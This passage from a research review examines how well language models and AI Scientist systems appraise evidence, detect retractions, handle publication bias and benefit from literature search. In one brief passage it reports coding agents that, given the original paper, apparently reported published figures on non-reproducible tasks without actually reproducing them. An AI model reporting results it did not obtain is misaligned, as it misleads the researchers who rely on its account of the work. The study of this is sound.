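The models' errors vary in direction. GPT-4o was more lenient than the human reviewers, while ChatGPT o3 was stricter. It rated 17 of the 50 trials as having a high risk of bias, compared with 11 for the panel and 6 for the published reviews. Most of the models that Nyrhi and colleagues tested raised at least some concerns about most trials. When a model rated a trial high risk on RoB 2, the published rating was also high only 31 to 50% of the time. An AI Scientist that excluded trials based on such ratings would discard a lot of evidence that reviewers accept.

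Some disagreements come from missing information. Reviewers need a trial's protocol to judge selective reporting, and the models in that study couldn't retrieve protocols, even when they had found the registration number. But filling in the human rating for selective reporting did not improve overall agreement.

In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment*, Lai, Lin and Liu (2026) turned the RoB 2 decision trees into written rules for o3-mini-high and tested the model twice on 29 trials. In 55 of its 74 disagreements with Cochrane's reviewers, the model had extracted the same facts but interpreted them differently. For example, a report may say that six patients dropped out, but the assessor still has to decide whether their reasons were related to the treatment. Extracting facts more accurately would therefore remove only a minority of the disagreements.

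All four studies ran their tests by May 2025 on models that are now several generations old, so their results are weak evidence of what a current frontier model can do, especially one that can look up a protocol by itself.

### Matching experts but missing contradictions

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (August 2026) reports more favourable results for AI. It used 24 papers on whether a virus resembling one found in mice causes breast cancer in people. Three experts and four models (GPT-5, GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash) answered the same long questionnaire about each paper's methods, reliability and strength of evidence.

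Adding GPT-5 or GPT-5 Nano to the group of experts made no overall difference to the group's agreement. The Gemini models were more lenient, particularly about causes. For example, one paper only correlated changes in mouse populations with rates of breast cancer, but one Gemini model judged that it met eight of ten criteria for showing that a microbe causes cancer, and the other judged that it met all ten.

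"Matching experts" is a fairly loose standard because the experts often differed. At least two of the three experts gave the same answer to 92% of multiple-choice questions, but Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was only 0.34. The researchers thought alpha was misleading and designed their own measures. That is defensible, but agreement between two of three experts is easy to reach, and it is guaranteed when a question has only two options.

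The models did much worse at finding contradictions within a paper. When they read the full text, none found more than one of the 13 contradictions a human evaluator had found. GPT-5 found 12, Gemini 2.5 Flash 11 and GPT-5 Nano 9 when they were given only the passages, tables or figures involved.

The study attributes this to the length of the papers. Length is probably part of the explanation, but the models given selected passages also didn't have to find them, and finding them may be the hardest part of the task. A research system could compare small parts of each paper in turn, though this would take many comparisons and create more chances for false alarms. On the full papers, GPT-5 reported two contradictions that were not real. It also found five real ones that the human had missed, so the human list was incomplete too.

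### Kurate and what could validate its scores

*Kurate* (Vowels and Cummins, 2026) is a system that appraises papers in bulk. It collects each paper with its registration, protocol and funding records, and uses language models to extract facts linked to passages in those documents. It then scores the study on eight dimensions: statistical power, causal identification, preregistration, selective reporting, measurement validity, planning of the analysis, transparency, and funding and conflicts of interest.

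The scores produce a grade from A to F. A separate set of rules can exclude a paper whatever its grade, for example if its randomisation was compromised. Vowels and Cummins applied the system to 4,347 medical papers, 3,913 of them reports of randomised trials. It excluded 2,287, including 72 of the 280 papers graded A.

An AI Scientist could use this kind of service instead of the citation counts that many systems rely on. Users can also inspect its judgements more easily because they can trace a low score to a particular passage, although the score can still be wrong.

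Vowels and Cummins have validated only Kurate's extraction of facts. On 60 documents not used to develop Kurate, its answers matched expert labels for 91% of items from protocols and 79% of items from published results. Vowels and Cummins have not yet tested its scores, grades or exclusions in this way, because no comparable set of expert judgements exists.

Extraction errors could affect the grades. Kurate correctly identified the justification for the sample size in only 17 of 30 published results. Low statistical power was the most common weakness it reported, in 64.4% of papers, and some of those papers may have included a sample-size justification that Kurate missed.

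The grades may also partly reflect whether a trial's registration and protocol are available. The share of papers graded A, B or C rose from 4.3% before 2000 to 71.0% in 2020–2026, and Vowels and Cummins note that registrations and protocols became more available over this period. A well-run trial from 1995 could get a low grade because nobody expected trials to be registered then.

They propose comparing Kurate with a panel of human raters. That would be useful, but the agreement studies suggest that the raters would disagree with each other, so the comparison should also report how much they agree.

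Another approach is to plant known flaws. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) inserted one error into each example of an AI research agent's reasoning, tool use or report, then had model judges score the clean and altered versions. Even the best judges scored the clean version higher in less than 55% of cases. Ties counted as failures, so this figure can't be compared directly with the 50% expected from guessing between two options. The same method could test Kurate by altering a sound trial report and checking whether the relevant score falls.

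A model's internal representations may also contain information about the strength of evidence that is missing from the grades it gives. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) tested 22 open-weight models, whose internal workings researchers can inspect. It could recover the strength of evidence behind a clinical claim from the models' internal representations, but not from their stated grades.

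The most convincing way to validate the grades would be to check whether later, larger trials on the same question confirm the findings of highly graded trials more often than those of lower-graded ones. This would test the grades against results instead of another person's opinion.

### When studies disagree

In a systematic review, experts rate individual studies and then decide what they show together. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, tested whether models reach the same conclusions as the experts when given the same studies. They wrote 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews, each asking whether a treatment made an outcome higher, lower or no different. A model could also answer that the effect was uncertain or the data insufficient.

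DeepSeek V3 was the most accurate of the 24 models, at 62.4%, followed by GPT-4.1 at 60.4%. DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every individual study supported the review's answer, but only 41% when none did. Polzak and colleagues conclude that the models lacked scepticism towards weak studies.

The drop from 92% to 41% is weaker evidence for that than it looks. Three small trials may each be too small to show a benefit that becomes clear when a reviewer combines them. No single trial would then support the review's answer, even if all three were well run, and the model's error would be statistical. DeepSeek V3 also decided whether each study supported the answer, so any misreading could affect both measures. Accuracy also fell as the reviewers' certainty in the evidence fell, which is better evidence. Instructing the models to consider each study's design and grade its evidence did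 not solve the problem.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts*, ran a larger test in November 2026, giving eight newer models 3,602 questions, each with two to four abstracts. In 780 cases, the abstracts conflicted and differences between the studies could not explain why. For each of these, human reviewers had confirmed that one conclusion was better supported, for instance because it came from a randomised trial instead of preliminary work.

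The models' conclusions matched the reviewers' in only 4.1% to 33.9% of these cases, even when the models were told that the evidence conflicted and that they should choose. The stronger models usually scored above 85% on the other kinds of question. In 69% of the failures, the model did not commit to a main conclusion.

Polzak and colleagues found almost the opposite, that models avoided answering "uncertain". The question format may explain much of the difference, since their models had to choose one of five answers, while Zhang and colleagues' models wrote their own. If so, a model's apparent confidence depends heavily on the format, and a research system shouldn't treat it as a stable judgement.

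Hedging is also sometimes justified. One question was how ANP, a hormone from the heart, affects renin, an enzyme from the kidney. Some rat studies reported that ANP stimulates renin, and others that it inhibits renin. The accepted answer was inhibition, but a careful scientist with only the abstracts might reasonably decline to choose. In 42% of its failures on these conflicts, Gemini 3.6 Flash, the best model on them, chose a conclusion that one of the abstracts supported. Zhang and colleagues ran Gemini with minimal reasoning and GPT-6.1 Terra with none, so the results probably understate what these models can do.

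Both studies cast doubt on whether medical training helps models judge evidence. Polzak and colleagues compared models given further training on medical text with their general versions, and found that the training improved none of them and usually made them worse. In Zhang and colleagues' test, a medical model with 27 billion parameters did worse overall than a general one with 9 billion. These results may not apply to training models to weigh studies, which is different from teaching them medical facts.

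How a system organises its evidence seems to matter more. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (Ai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 718 claims that expert-run databases had accepted or rejected. On 406 claims from molecular biology, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the expected verdict 60.3% of the time when it read one abstract chosen by experts. With five abstracts from an ordinary search, its accuracy fell to 52.2%, slightly less than it would have scored by answering "supported" every time. The model often treated a lack of support in the abstracts as evidence against the claim.

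ProClaim, the claim-checking agent that improved when it used the EMBL AI Librarian, extracts facts from each paper and labels each fact as supporting or opposing the claim. Ai and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same retrieved papers in different forms for 200 claims. It reached the expected verdict 77% of the time from the labelled facts, 70% from the full texts and 65% from the abstracts. Labelling the evidence before reaching a verdict therefore helped, even though a much smaller model did the labelling.

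### Testing judgements against measured results

All the tests of conflicting evidence so far use human conclusions as the standard. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, used held-out experimental results. Their benchmark, EDB-Bio, might ask whether a drug makes a gene more active in a particular cancer cell. The model sees up to 16 results from related experiments and states the probability $p$ that the hypothesis is true. The researchers then compare it with the outcome $\theta$ of the experiment that tested the hypothesis directly, which is 1 if the result supported it and 0 if not. The average penalty over $N$ hypotheses is the Brier score:

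$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-\theta_i)^2$$

Half of the hypotheses are true, so answering 50% every time scores 0.25, and lower is better. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 did not score significantly better than that. Given one true and one false hypothesis, they would still rate the true one higher about three-quarters of the time. Their main problem was that their probabilities were generally too low.

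Igoe and colleagues then trained versions of a much smaller open model on this task. The best version learned directly from the correct answers, without reinforcement learning. It reached a Brier score of 0.177 and also ranked the hypotheses better than the frontier models did, but the versions trained with reinforcement learning gave more reliable probabilities. Training can improve this part of appraisal, but reinforcement learning again does not look essential.

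The researchers also trained a model on two areas of biology and tested it on a third. Its probabilities were still sensible, but it lost much of its ability to rank the hypotheses. This is some of the best evidence that weighing results requires knowledge of the field, because the model must know which related experiments are relevant. But EDB-Bio presents each result as a short, standard summary, so it doesn't test whether a model would notice a badly run experiment.

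### Appraisal outside medicine

Many of the rules for medical trials exist because people differ, drop out of studies and react to knowing what treatment they received. Vowels, who moved from machine learning to psychology and medicine, writes in the *Kurate* paper that research on people often has small effects, noisy measurements and experiments that are hard to repeat. These problems are much less common in engineering, so a checklist written for trials can contain the wrong questions for engineering studies.

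Kurate's present rules would probably exclude a machine-learning paper claiming that one model is more accurate than another, because such a paper has no patients to randomise and usually no registered plan. It is more useful to ask whether the test examples leaked into the training data, whether the authors tuned their own method more carefully than its rival, and whether the advantage survives a change of random starting values. Selective reporting is still a concern, since authors can leave out the benchmarks on which their method lost. An AI Scientist can often judge such a paper better by running its code than by only reading it.

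In chemistry, a trace of metal left in a flask may cause a reaction that chemists credit to something else. An assessor needs to know whether the product was pure, whether the measurements identify it correctly and whether another laboratory has made it by the same method. Much of that evidence is in spectra and supplementary files, which a system that reads only abstracts will miss.

Mathematics needs a different approach, which is to check each step of a proof and every earlier result it uses, because a single gap can invalidate it. A proof isn't correct just because other papers rely on the theorem. Software can do the checking if somebody has written the proof in a formal language, but a person or model must still confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims. If one paper presents a proof of a statement and another gives a counterexample, averaging them makes no sense,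 because either they use different definitions or at least one contains an error.

Ai and colleagues ran one of the few tests outside biology, using claims from astronomy and nuclear physics. The nuclear claims concern whether an atomic nucleus has a particular long-lived excited state. ProClaim gave the expected verdict on 52% of them, while two general agents, Claude Code and Codex, did so on 22% and 19%, mostly because they often declined to answer. But the databases supported 77 of the 85 claims, so answering "supported" every time would have scored 91%. As with the trial ratings, the raw percentages are little help in judging whether any of the systems could tell a sound result from a mistaken one.

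## Retractions and missing negative results in the literature

An assessor can read a paper closely, rate its risk of bias correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion, for two reasons. The journal may have retracted (formally withdrawn) the paper, sometimes years after publication. Or the paper may report the one success among many attempts. Suppose 20 laboratories test a useless drug, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. On average, one of them will see an effect. If only that laboratory publishes, its paper can look flawless, because the problem is that the other 19 results are missing. Researchers call this publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than null results, which show no effect.

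### What models remember about retractions

In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open-weight models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers and asked whether each one had been retracted. The models ran offline, so they had to rely on memory. The papers had attracted a lot of attention online and were retracted well before the models' training data ended, so the test should have been easy. GPT OSS 120B recognised 18% of the retractions, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 70B 12%.

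All three models recognised the same 14 retractions, whereas independent guesses at those rates would have agreed on fewer than one, so the correct answers were not just luck. But the reasons the models gave were often wrong. For many of the "not retracted" answers, the only reason given was that the text did not mention a retraction, which suggests that the models had checked the abstract for a notice instead of using information learned in training.

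Given the titles and abstracts of papers in good standing, the models wrongly flagged a retraction in only 28 of about 49,000 usable answers (0.06%). But retractions are so uncommon that most warnings could still be false. If 200 papers in a collection of 100,000 had been retracted, a model with an 18% detection rate would flag 36 of them and miss 164. At the same false alarm rate, it would also flag about 57 sound papers.

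Asking a model to check papers for errors doesn't solve the problem either. When Thelwall tested whether the models could identify clear errors in the methods of published papers, they flagged such errors in most papers, and Gemma did so in at least 97% of papers from each of eight journals. In an earlier experiment, described in Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*, Thelwall and colleagues had ChatGPT assess 217 retracted or questioned papers 30 times each. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned the retractions or concerns.

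Training data may explain part of this. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, estimated that peS2o, a public training corpus of scientific papers, contains about 12,229 of the 38,422 retracted papers searched for, roughly a third. For 79% of a sample, nothing in the corpus mentioned the retraction. The estimate relies on matching titles and years, and a single AI model did the checking. Gracia also co-founded a company that develops the measurement tool. Missing notices probably don't fully explain Thelwall's results, because retractions of famous papers make the news, and models are trained on news as well as papers.

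### Looking up a paper's status

Gracia also took a random sample of 400 papers from the Retraction Watch database, all retracted at least two years earlier. OpenAlex, a free index of research, contained 397 of them and marked 392 of those as retracted, or nearly 99%, compared with 18% for the best of Thelwall's models. The two sets of papers differ, but that can't explain such a large gap.

The 99% figure is partly circular, however, because OpenAlex uses data from Retraction Watch. It shows that OpenAlex copies the Retraction Watch database well, but not that the database is complete. *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (MIT Technology Review, 2025) reports that Retraction Watch co-founder Ivan Oransky avoids calling the database comprehensive because accurate records require manual work that nobody can fully fund. The sample also can't show how quickly a new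 retraction reaches the index.

A lookup can also wrongly show a paper as retracted. Hauschke and Nazarovets (2024), in *(Non-)retracted academic papers in OpenAlex*, found that OpenAlex had put several kinds of notice into one true-or-false field, so papers with corrections or expressions of concern appeared as retracted. One was the 2020 paper that introduced a PCR test for the COVID-19 virus. Portenoy (2024), in *Retractions data update*, confirmed that the mistake had affected about 2,300 papers and that OpenAlex had fixed it.

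A research system should therefore read the retraction notice instead of deleting every flagged paper. Among the retracted papers that Gracia matched, 27% of the notices cited errors or unreliable results, while 10% cited duplicate publication, in which case the finding may still be true.

Models seem able to use information about corrections once they have it. Gracia showed five models the original and corrected versions of passages from European Union law and asked which version applied. Without labels, they chose correctly 53% of the time. When labels gave the dates and identified the correction, the four larger models were right 99 to 100% of the time. The test was easy and did not involve papers, but it suggests that the errors came mainly from the missing labels.

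Search tools, including those designed for scientists, do not necessarily check for retractions. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) tested nine free AI tools in mid-2025 on 15 retracted papers. Each tool was given five tasks per paper, including summarising the topic and stating whether the paper had been retracted. ChatGPT 5 did best, completing all five tasks correctly for eight papers. Three tools marketed to researchers (Consensus, SciSpace and ScienceOS) did not complete all five correctly for any paper. The scoring was strict, and the versions tested are now old.

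The closest thing to a before-and-after test of a retraction check comes from MIT Technology Review, which in June 2025 asked research tools questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Consensus used 18 of the papers without a warning. The company then added retraction data from several sources, and in August its tool cited only five. Other changes to the product may have helped, but such a large drop suggests that the retraction data removed most of the problem. Other systems can easily add a similar check. PaperQA2 now checks for retractions when it collects a paper's details, according to Edison Scientific's *PaperQA2* documentation, and CytoCoScientist removes retracted articles in its first screen.

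Papers that build on retracted ones are harder to deal with. Gracia found that 53% of the sampled retracted papers had been cited a year or more after their retraction. Of the 24 such citations that Gracia's AI reader could check, none mentioned the retraction and 15 relied on the retracted paper's results. Those 24 are too few to give a reliable rate, but they show why a search module may need to check for retractions among a paper's references as well as check the paper itself.

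Checking for retractions is one part of judging evidence that needs little specialist knowledge. A general agent with access to a good database can do it without training in biology or psychology.

### The null result gap

No similar lookup exists for a study that nobody published. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, argues that AI Scientists will inherit this bias from the literature and make it worse. The argument starts with a quantity called the null result gap:

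$$\Delta = P(\text{looks successful} \mid \text{published}) - P(\text{holds up} \mid \text{published})$$

For a hypothesis picked from the published literature, the first probability is the chance that the literature presents it as successful, and the second is the chance that it is true or holds up when researchers repeat the study. The gap is the share of published hypotheses that look successful minus the share that are true or hold up.

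For psychology, Chauhan assumes that the literature presents 92% of its hypotheses as successful. A project that repeated 100 psychology studies found that about 36% replicated, which gives

$$\Delta = 0.92 - 0.36 = 0.56$$

Chauhan's rough estimates are 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology. All three estimates are uncertain, partly because a failed replication doesn't prove that the original hypothesis was false.

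Despite its name, the gap measures how far the literature exaggerates its successes, not how many null results are missing. Suppose researchers test 100 hypotheses, 20 turn out to be true, and journals publish only those 20. Every published hypothesis looks successful and is true, so the gap is zero, even though 80 null results are missing. An AI Scientist could still waste months repeating those 80 failures.

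### Can a research system multiply the bias?

Chauhan describes three stages that could add to the bias. Retrieval may favour supportive papers because their wording resembles the hypothesis. A model may then turn mixed evidence into a confident story, and an automated reviewer may prefer that story to a more cautious one. Chauhan gives each stage a multiplier and calls their product the amplification index:

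$$A_\Delta = \alpha_1\alpha_2\alpha_3 = 1.4 \times 1.3 \times 1.2 \approx 2.18$$

Chauhan chose these multipliers after looking at related research, and nobody has measured them in an AI Scientist. The retrieval figure of 1.4, for example, draws on a study of social-science experiments in which strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null ones. Chauhan acknowledges that a difference of 40 points is not the same as a multiplier of 1.4. The figure may also count the bias twice, since that study measured what journals publish, which the null result gap is already supposed to cover.

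Chauhan shows that smaller multipliers, such as 1.1 for every stage, still produce amplification. But the definition requires each multiplier to be at least 1, so the index cannot show a system reducing the bias. A reviewer that required contrary evidence might have a multiplier of 0.5, which would lower the product to 0.91. Models also don't always lean towards positive conclusions. In the tests of conflicting biomedical abstracts, they often did not commit to one, and on the held-out biology experiments the frontier models' probabilities were generally too low.

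Multiplying the figures also assumes the stages are independent. Chauhan expects them to reinforce each other, which would make the true amplification higher than the index. They could also overlap, since the writing stage has fewer negative studies to omit if retrieval has already left them out.

The paper also defines the index in two ways. The first is the product above, 2.18. The second includes the gap itself:

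$$A_\Delta = \Delta\,\alpha_1\alpha_2\alpha_3 = 0.56 \times 2.18 \approx 1.22$$

The second version is hard to interpret because a gap between two probabilities can't be larger than 1. Chauhan says that the index is not a probability, and that a value this high means the system has little pressure left to represent negative evidence. It is still unclear what the multipliers multiply.

One sensible interpretation is to apply these multipliers to odds. If 92% of hypotheses look successful, the odds are 11.5 to 1. Multiplying by 2.18 gives about 25 to 1, or 96%, so the psychology gap would grow only from 0.56 to 0.60. The same multiplier would move a balanced literature further, from 50% positive to 69%. On this reading, the pipeline would do the most damage where the published evidence is still mixed.

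Chauhan's basic concern is reasonable, because each stage could plausibly favour positive findings. The calculation does not show that existing systems double the bias, and Chauhan says the estimates still need to be calibrated against real systems.

### How a query can miss a refutation

Chauhan's main example is ego depletion, the idea that self-control draws on a limited supply that earlier effort uses up. Many studies supported it, but in 2016 a large replication across several laboratories found little sign of the effect. Chauhan imagines an AI Scientist that looks for ways to improve self-control, finds only the earlier studies and proposes a treatment based on them, citing only real papers.

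The wording of a query could cause this. Suppose the system searches for "rest breaks restore self-control after demanding tasks". Abstracts of supportive studies are likely to contain many of those words. The title of the 2016 paper, "A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect", contains none of them. Its abstract may contain a few, but a keyword engine could easily rank it below dozens of supportive papers. A search for "ego depletion replication" would probably find it immediately.

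To write the second query, the searcher needs to know what psychologists call the effect. A search agent could learn the name from its first results, then search for that name with words such as "replication", "failed" or "no effect". This takes some knowledge of the field, but looking for failed replications is useful in almost any field.

The example is hypothetical, and a current frontier model probably already knows about the dispute over ego depletion. The risk would be greater with a more obscure effect. Chauhan also cites evidence that authors tend to leave negative findings out of titles, abstracts and keywords. An agent that searches only abstracts, as those in *PaperSearchQA* do, could miss such a finding even with a well-written query.

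Rewording a query won't find a study that nobody published. In medicine, a trial registry can at least show that researchers planned a trial whose results never appeared, and BioAgents already searches one. Many other fields have no comparable record.

### Proposed remedies

Chauhan recommends machine-readable databases of null results that list each study's hypothesis, method and effect size. Chauhan also recommends that developers publish a "corpus card" stating what their system can search, how much of that is negative findings and whether they filter out retracted papers. Better databases would address the shortage of negative results most directly, but somebody would have to persuade researchers to write up their null results.

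Chauhan also proposes a score for how a system handles retractions:

$$R_a = 1 - \frac{\text{retracted papers used as support without a warning}}{\max(1,\ \text{all citations used as support})}$$

A report with 40 supporting citations, one of them to a retracted paper, would score 0.975. The score would be the same whether that paper supplied a background detail or the report's main conclusion. Chauhan expects typical scores to be around 0.998 because retractions are rare, so the score would mainly be informative on disputed topics.

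Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, worry that an agent may keep returning to a group of papers that cite one another and choose evidence that supports its hypothesis. They propose logging the variety of its queries and sources, along with its "confirmation ratio". If variety fell too low or the ratio rose too high, the agent would have to search with new vocabulary and look for evidence against its hypothesis.

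They propose measuring variety with entropy. If $p_i$ is the share of recent queries about topic $i$, then

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Eight queries about one topic have an entropy of 0, and eight spread evenly over four topics have an entropy of 2. Entropy could reveal that an agent is stuck, but not necessarily that it is biased. An agent could search for a drug's benefits in four diseases and score 2 without ever searching for a failed trial. The confirmation ratio is a better measure of bias, but it should also be high when a hypothesis is true. A high value is therefore a reason to search further rather than proof of bias.

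Both papers argue for these remedies without testing them. The change at Consensus gives some support for lookups, and ContraCrow, the tool built on PaperQA2, shows that a system can find published evidence against a claim. Neither result shows whether a deliberate search for contrary evidence would change what an AI Scientist concludes.

Chauhan suggests building test collections with a known share of null results. Researchers could use them to run the same agent with and without an instruction to look for failed replications, then compare how many null studies it finds and what it concludes. They would also need to include true hypotheses, in case the instruction makes the agent reject sound findings.

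## Research with and without literature search

The systems described so far search the literature because their builders decided they should, but a description of a system can't show whether that decision was right. An ablation that switches off the search tool gives stronger evidence, because a consistent difference in the results must come from the search or from something else removed with it.

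Few teams have compared whole research projects done with and without literature search. Most of the tests below cover one part of the work, such as proving a theorem or improving an algorithm. They also measure the value of a system's search tool, which may be much less than the value of the literature. Kim and colleagues found that even a frontier agent missed about half of the papers that researchers credited, so a small gain from searching may only mean that the system searched badly.

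### Proving theorems

In *PACE*, Miao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a mathematics agent that plans a proof, attempts it and has separate reviewers check it. They asked the agent to prove 51 results from 24 published papers, mostly on optimisation, with three levels of access to the literature. With no web access, it had to rely on what its model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had learned in training. With "frozen" access, it could search titles and abstracts on arXiv, but only for versions posted before the proof it was looking for became public. With live access, it could use the whole web.

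A second model, GPT-6 Astra, marked each proof against a hidden scheme that divides the argument into weighted parts adding up to 100.

| Access to the literature | Average proof score | Share of the argument fully proved | Complete proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3 | 54.6% | 18 of 51 |
| Frozen abstracts | 75.2 | 60.8% | 20 of 51 |
| Live web | 80.8 | 68.9% | 29 of 51 |

The proof score for a task can be written as

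$$Q = W + R - \Delta$$

where $W$ is the weight of the parts that the agent proved in full, $R$ is partial credit for the other parts, and $\Delta$ is a deduction for additional gaps. Frozen abstracts raised the average of $W$ by 6.2 points, while the average of $R - \Delta$ fell by 1.3. The abstracts therefore seem to have helped the agent finish steps that it would otherwise have left incomplete. An abstract rarely contains a proof, but it can tell the agent that a useful result exists and roughly what it says.

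The gain from frozen abstracts is modest. The agent attempted each task once under each condition, and it could easily complete two more or two fewer proofs if it tried again.

Live access made a much larger difference, but this result is harder to interpret. Every task asks for a proof that has already been published, so a web search can return the paper that contains it. Live access also gives the agent full texts and newer work, and it is unclear from the scores how many of the nine extra proofs came from reading the answer. Finding a published proof spoils the experiment because the tasks are meant to stand in for unsolved problems, although in ordinary use it would be a success, since the system could cite the proof.

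If GPT-5.6 Sol's training data included some of these proofs, its score without web access would be too high and searching would look less useful than it is. Freezing the search tool doesn't prevent this, but Miao and colleagues reduced the risk by favouring recent papers.

How the agent organised its work seems to have mattered more than the abstracts. PACE without search scored higher than five other methods that used the same model with the frozen search. Those methods ranged from a single prompt to full research agents and scored between 59.3 and 68.1.

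### Theories from memory and from papers

Jansen and colleagues ran a larger comparison with Theorizer, the Ai2 system that proposes general laws from the literature. They gave it 100 questions about AI and language processing, and GPT-4.1 wrote theories either from memory or using evidence extracted from up to 100 retrieved papers. They ran both conditions twice, once asking for accurate theories and once for novel ones, and then looked for papers from the second half of 2025 that had tested the theories' predictions.

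| | Accurate, from memory | Accurate, from papers | Novel, from memory | Novel, from papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws that a later paper tested | 45% | 51% | 4% | 16% |
| Average support for tested laws | 88% | 90% | 34% | 61% |
| Model's own estimate that its laws were true | 79% | 83% | 67% | 76% |

When the model aimed for accuracy, reading papers made little difference. Safe generalisations about a well-known field are probably easy to write from memory, and later papers tend to support them. They may also look better than they are because researchers publish fewer negative results. When the model aimed for novelty, reading nearly doubled the support for its laws. This second result is more relevant to an AI Scientist, which is supposed to propose new ideas. But it rests on fewer cases, because later papers had tested only 34 of the novel laws written from memory and 121 of those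 written from papers.

Some of the advantage comes from reading newer work. GPT-4.1's knowledge ended in June 2024, but the retrieved papers ran up to June 2025, just before the test period. Access to recent work is a real benefit of searching, but this comparison can't separate it from the benefit of giving the model older evidence. A third condition, limited to papers from before June 2024, would separate the two.

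The test may also favour the laws written from papers, because Paper Finder searched for both the papers used to write them and the later papers used to test them. A law that uses wording from the first set of papers may be easier for Paper Finder to match with a later study. This could explain part of the difference in how many laws were tested, but is less likely to explain the difference in support.

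### Algorithms and machine learning

*Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tests search in scientific coding. Its system, DeepEvolve, improves an algorithm by repeatedly editing and running its code. Before each round of editing, one model plans research questions, another searches the web and a third writes a proposal. The researchers removed these three steps on two of their nine tasks.

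On predicting properties of molecules, the score rose from 0.791 to 0.797 without the research steps and to 0.815 with them, so about three-quarters of the total improvement depended on those steps. On packing circles into a square, the score rose from 0.389 to 2.735 without the research steps and to 2.981 with them. The system achieved about 90% of this improvement by editing and testing alone, largely because the starting program was written for 26 circles and often failed with other numbers of circles.

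Along with the search, the ablation removed the steps that made the system plan and compare several ideas before writing code. A fairer test would keep the planning and block only web access. The packing result also has a leakage problem, because the task came partly from a public website of known packings, which a web search might find. The models also date from 2024 and 2025.

A test from October 2026 came close to a null result. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) studied agents competing in past contests on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. Some agents had a tool for searching Hugging Face for pretrained models. The tool serves a similar purpose to literature search, since the agent uses it to look for earlier work to build on, but it searches for models rather than papers.

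With the model GLM 5.2, the tool raised the agent's average position from the 55th to the 57th percentile of human entries. The 95% confidence interval for this gain only just excluded zero, and the researchers ran nine such comparisons, so the gain could easily be chance. With a preview version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the gain was 0.4 points. The researchers also tested the tool in 12-hour sessions, combined with helper agents and stricter rules for checking results. The combination produced a gain of about four points, which was within the uncertainty.

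Searching should help less than usual in these contests. Many are years old, so a current model has probably learned which pretrained models suit them. The agent can also test an idea within hours, so it can replace some reading with trial and error. A biologist whose experiment takes three months has much more to gain from finding out that somebody has already tried it.

Brilliantov and colleagues also found that one long session with a plain coding agent matched or beat four more elaborate research systems when all used the same frontier model. This supports the view that strong models need little scaffolding. But the researchers did not test the systems' literature tools separately, so the result provides little evidence about whether the agents need to read the literature.

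### When reading misleads the system

Reading papers can also make a system's output less original. When Jansen and colleagues asked for accurate theories, a model classified 69% of the laws written from memory as describing a new effect, compared with 36% of those written from papers. They suggest that the retrieved papers may anchor the system to existing findings.

The comparison exaggerates this problem because the judge checked novelty only against the retrieved papers. A law written from memory could repeat a well-known result from another paper and still count as new. On a separate 10-point novelty rating that did not use those papers, the two kinds of accurate theory both averaged 5.8.

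When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 the same question many times, it soon produced almost nothing but duplicates if it worked from memory, and it repeated itself less if it had papers to read. After 40 theories, about a third of the laws from one condition still had no match in the other, so using both conditions would produce more distinct laws than running either for longer.

Anchoring does more harm when the paper contains the number the agent is supposed to check. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), agents tried to reproduce published results from the original data and code. Giving them the paper as well made them more accurate overall. But some results could not be reproduced because data or code was missing, and the right answer was to say so. On those tasks, having the paper systematically biased the agents' answers, presumably because they could report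 the published figure without reproducing it. An AI Scientist could avoid this by running its own analysis before it looks up the earlier result.

### How far memory can replace searching

Theorizer's literature method also cost almost seven times as much as writing from memory and took 15 to 30 minutes per question. If newer models can answer more from memory, searching might eventually stop being worth the extra time and money. In *PaperSearchQA*, for example, when neither model searched, the larger one answered more questions than the smaller one.

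The best evidence on this comes from *MagTrace* (Sun and Peng, 2026), which tested Claude Sonnet 5 on the magnetic order of 18 materials, meaning the pattern in which the atoms' magnetic moments point. This is a lookup task, but research depends on it because a simulation that starts from the wrong order can reach the wrong conclusion. The model answered six times per material under each of three conditions: from memory, from the abstracts returned by one fixed search, and as an agent that searched four databases repeatedly and read open-access papers.

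| | Memory | One search | Full agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score, from 0 to 1 | 0.548 | 0.676 | 0.839 |
| Answers with no credit for correctness, out of 108 | 49 | 7 | 1 |
| Orders with no propagation vector | 32% | 85% | 50% |
| Correct when the model's confidence was 80 or more out of 100 | 65% | 76% | 85% |

A simulation needs the propagation vector, which describes how the magnetic pattern repeats through the crystal. Abstracts often give only the general type of magnetic order, and the model that read them usually left the vector out. A shallow search therefore made the answers correct more often but less useful, while the full agent recovered much of the missing detail.

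Sun and Peng repeated the experiment with three newer models, Claude Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. The full agent still had the highest average with all three. With two of them, however, its lead over memory was within the uncertainty, and memory had a higher average than the single search. This is good evidence that better models need a simple search less. The test used 18 materials, though, so it could have missed a moderate advantage for the full agent.

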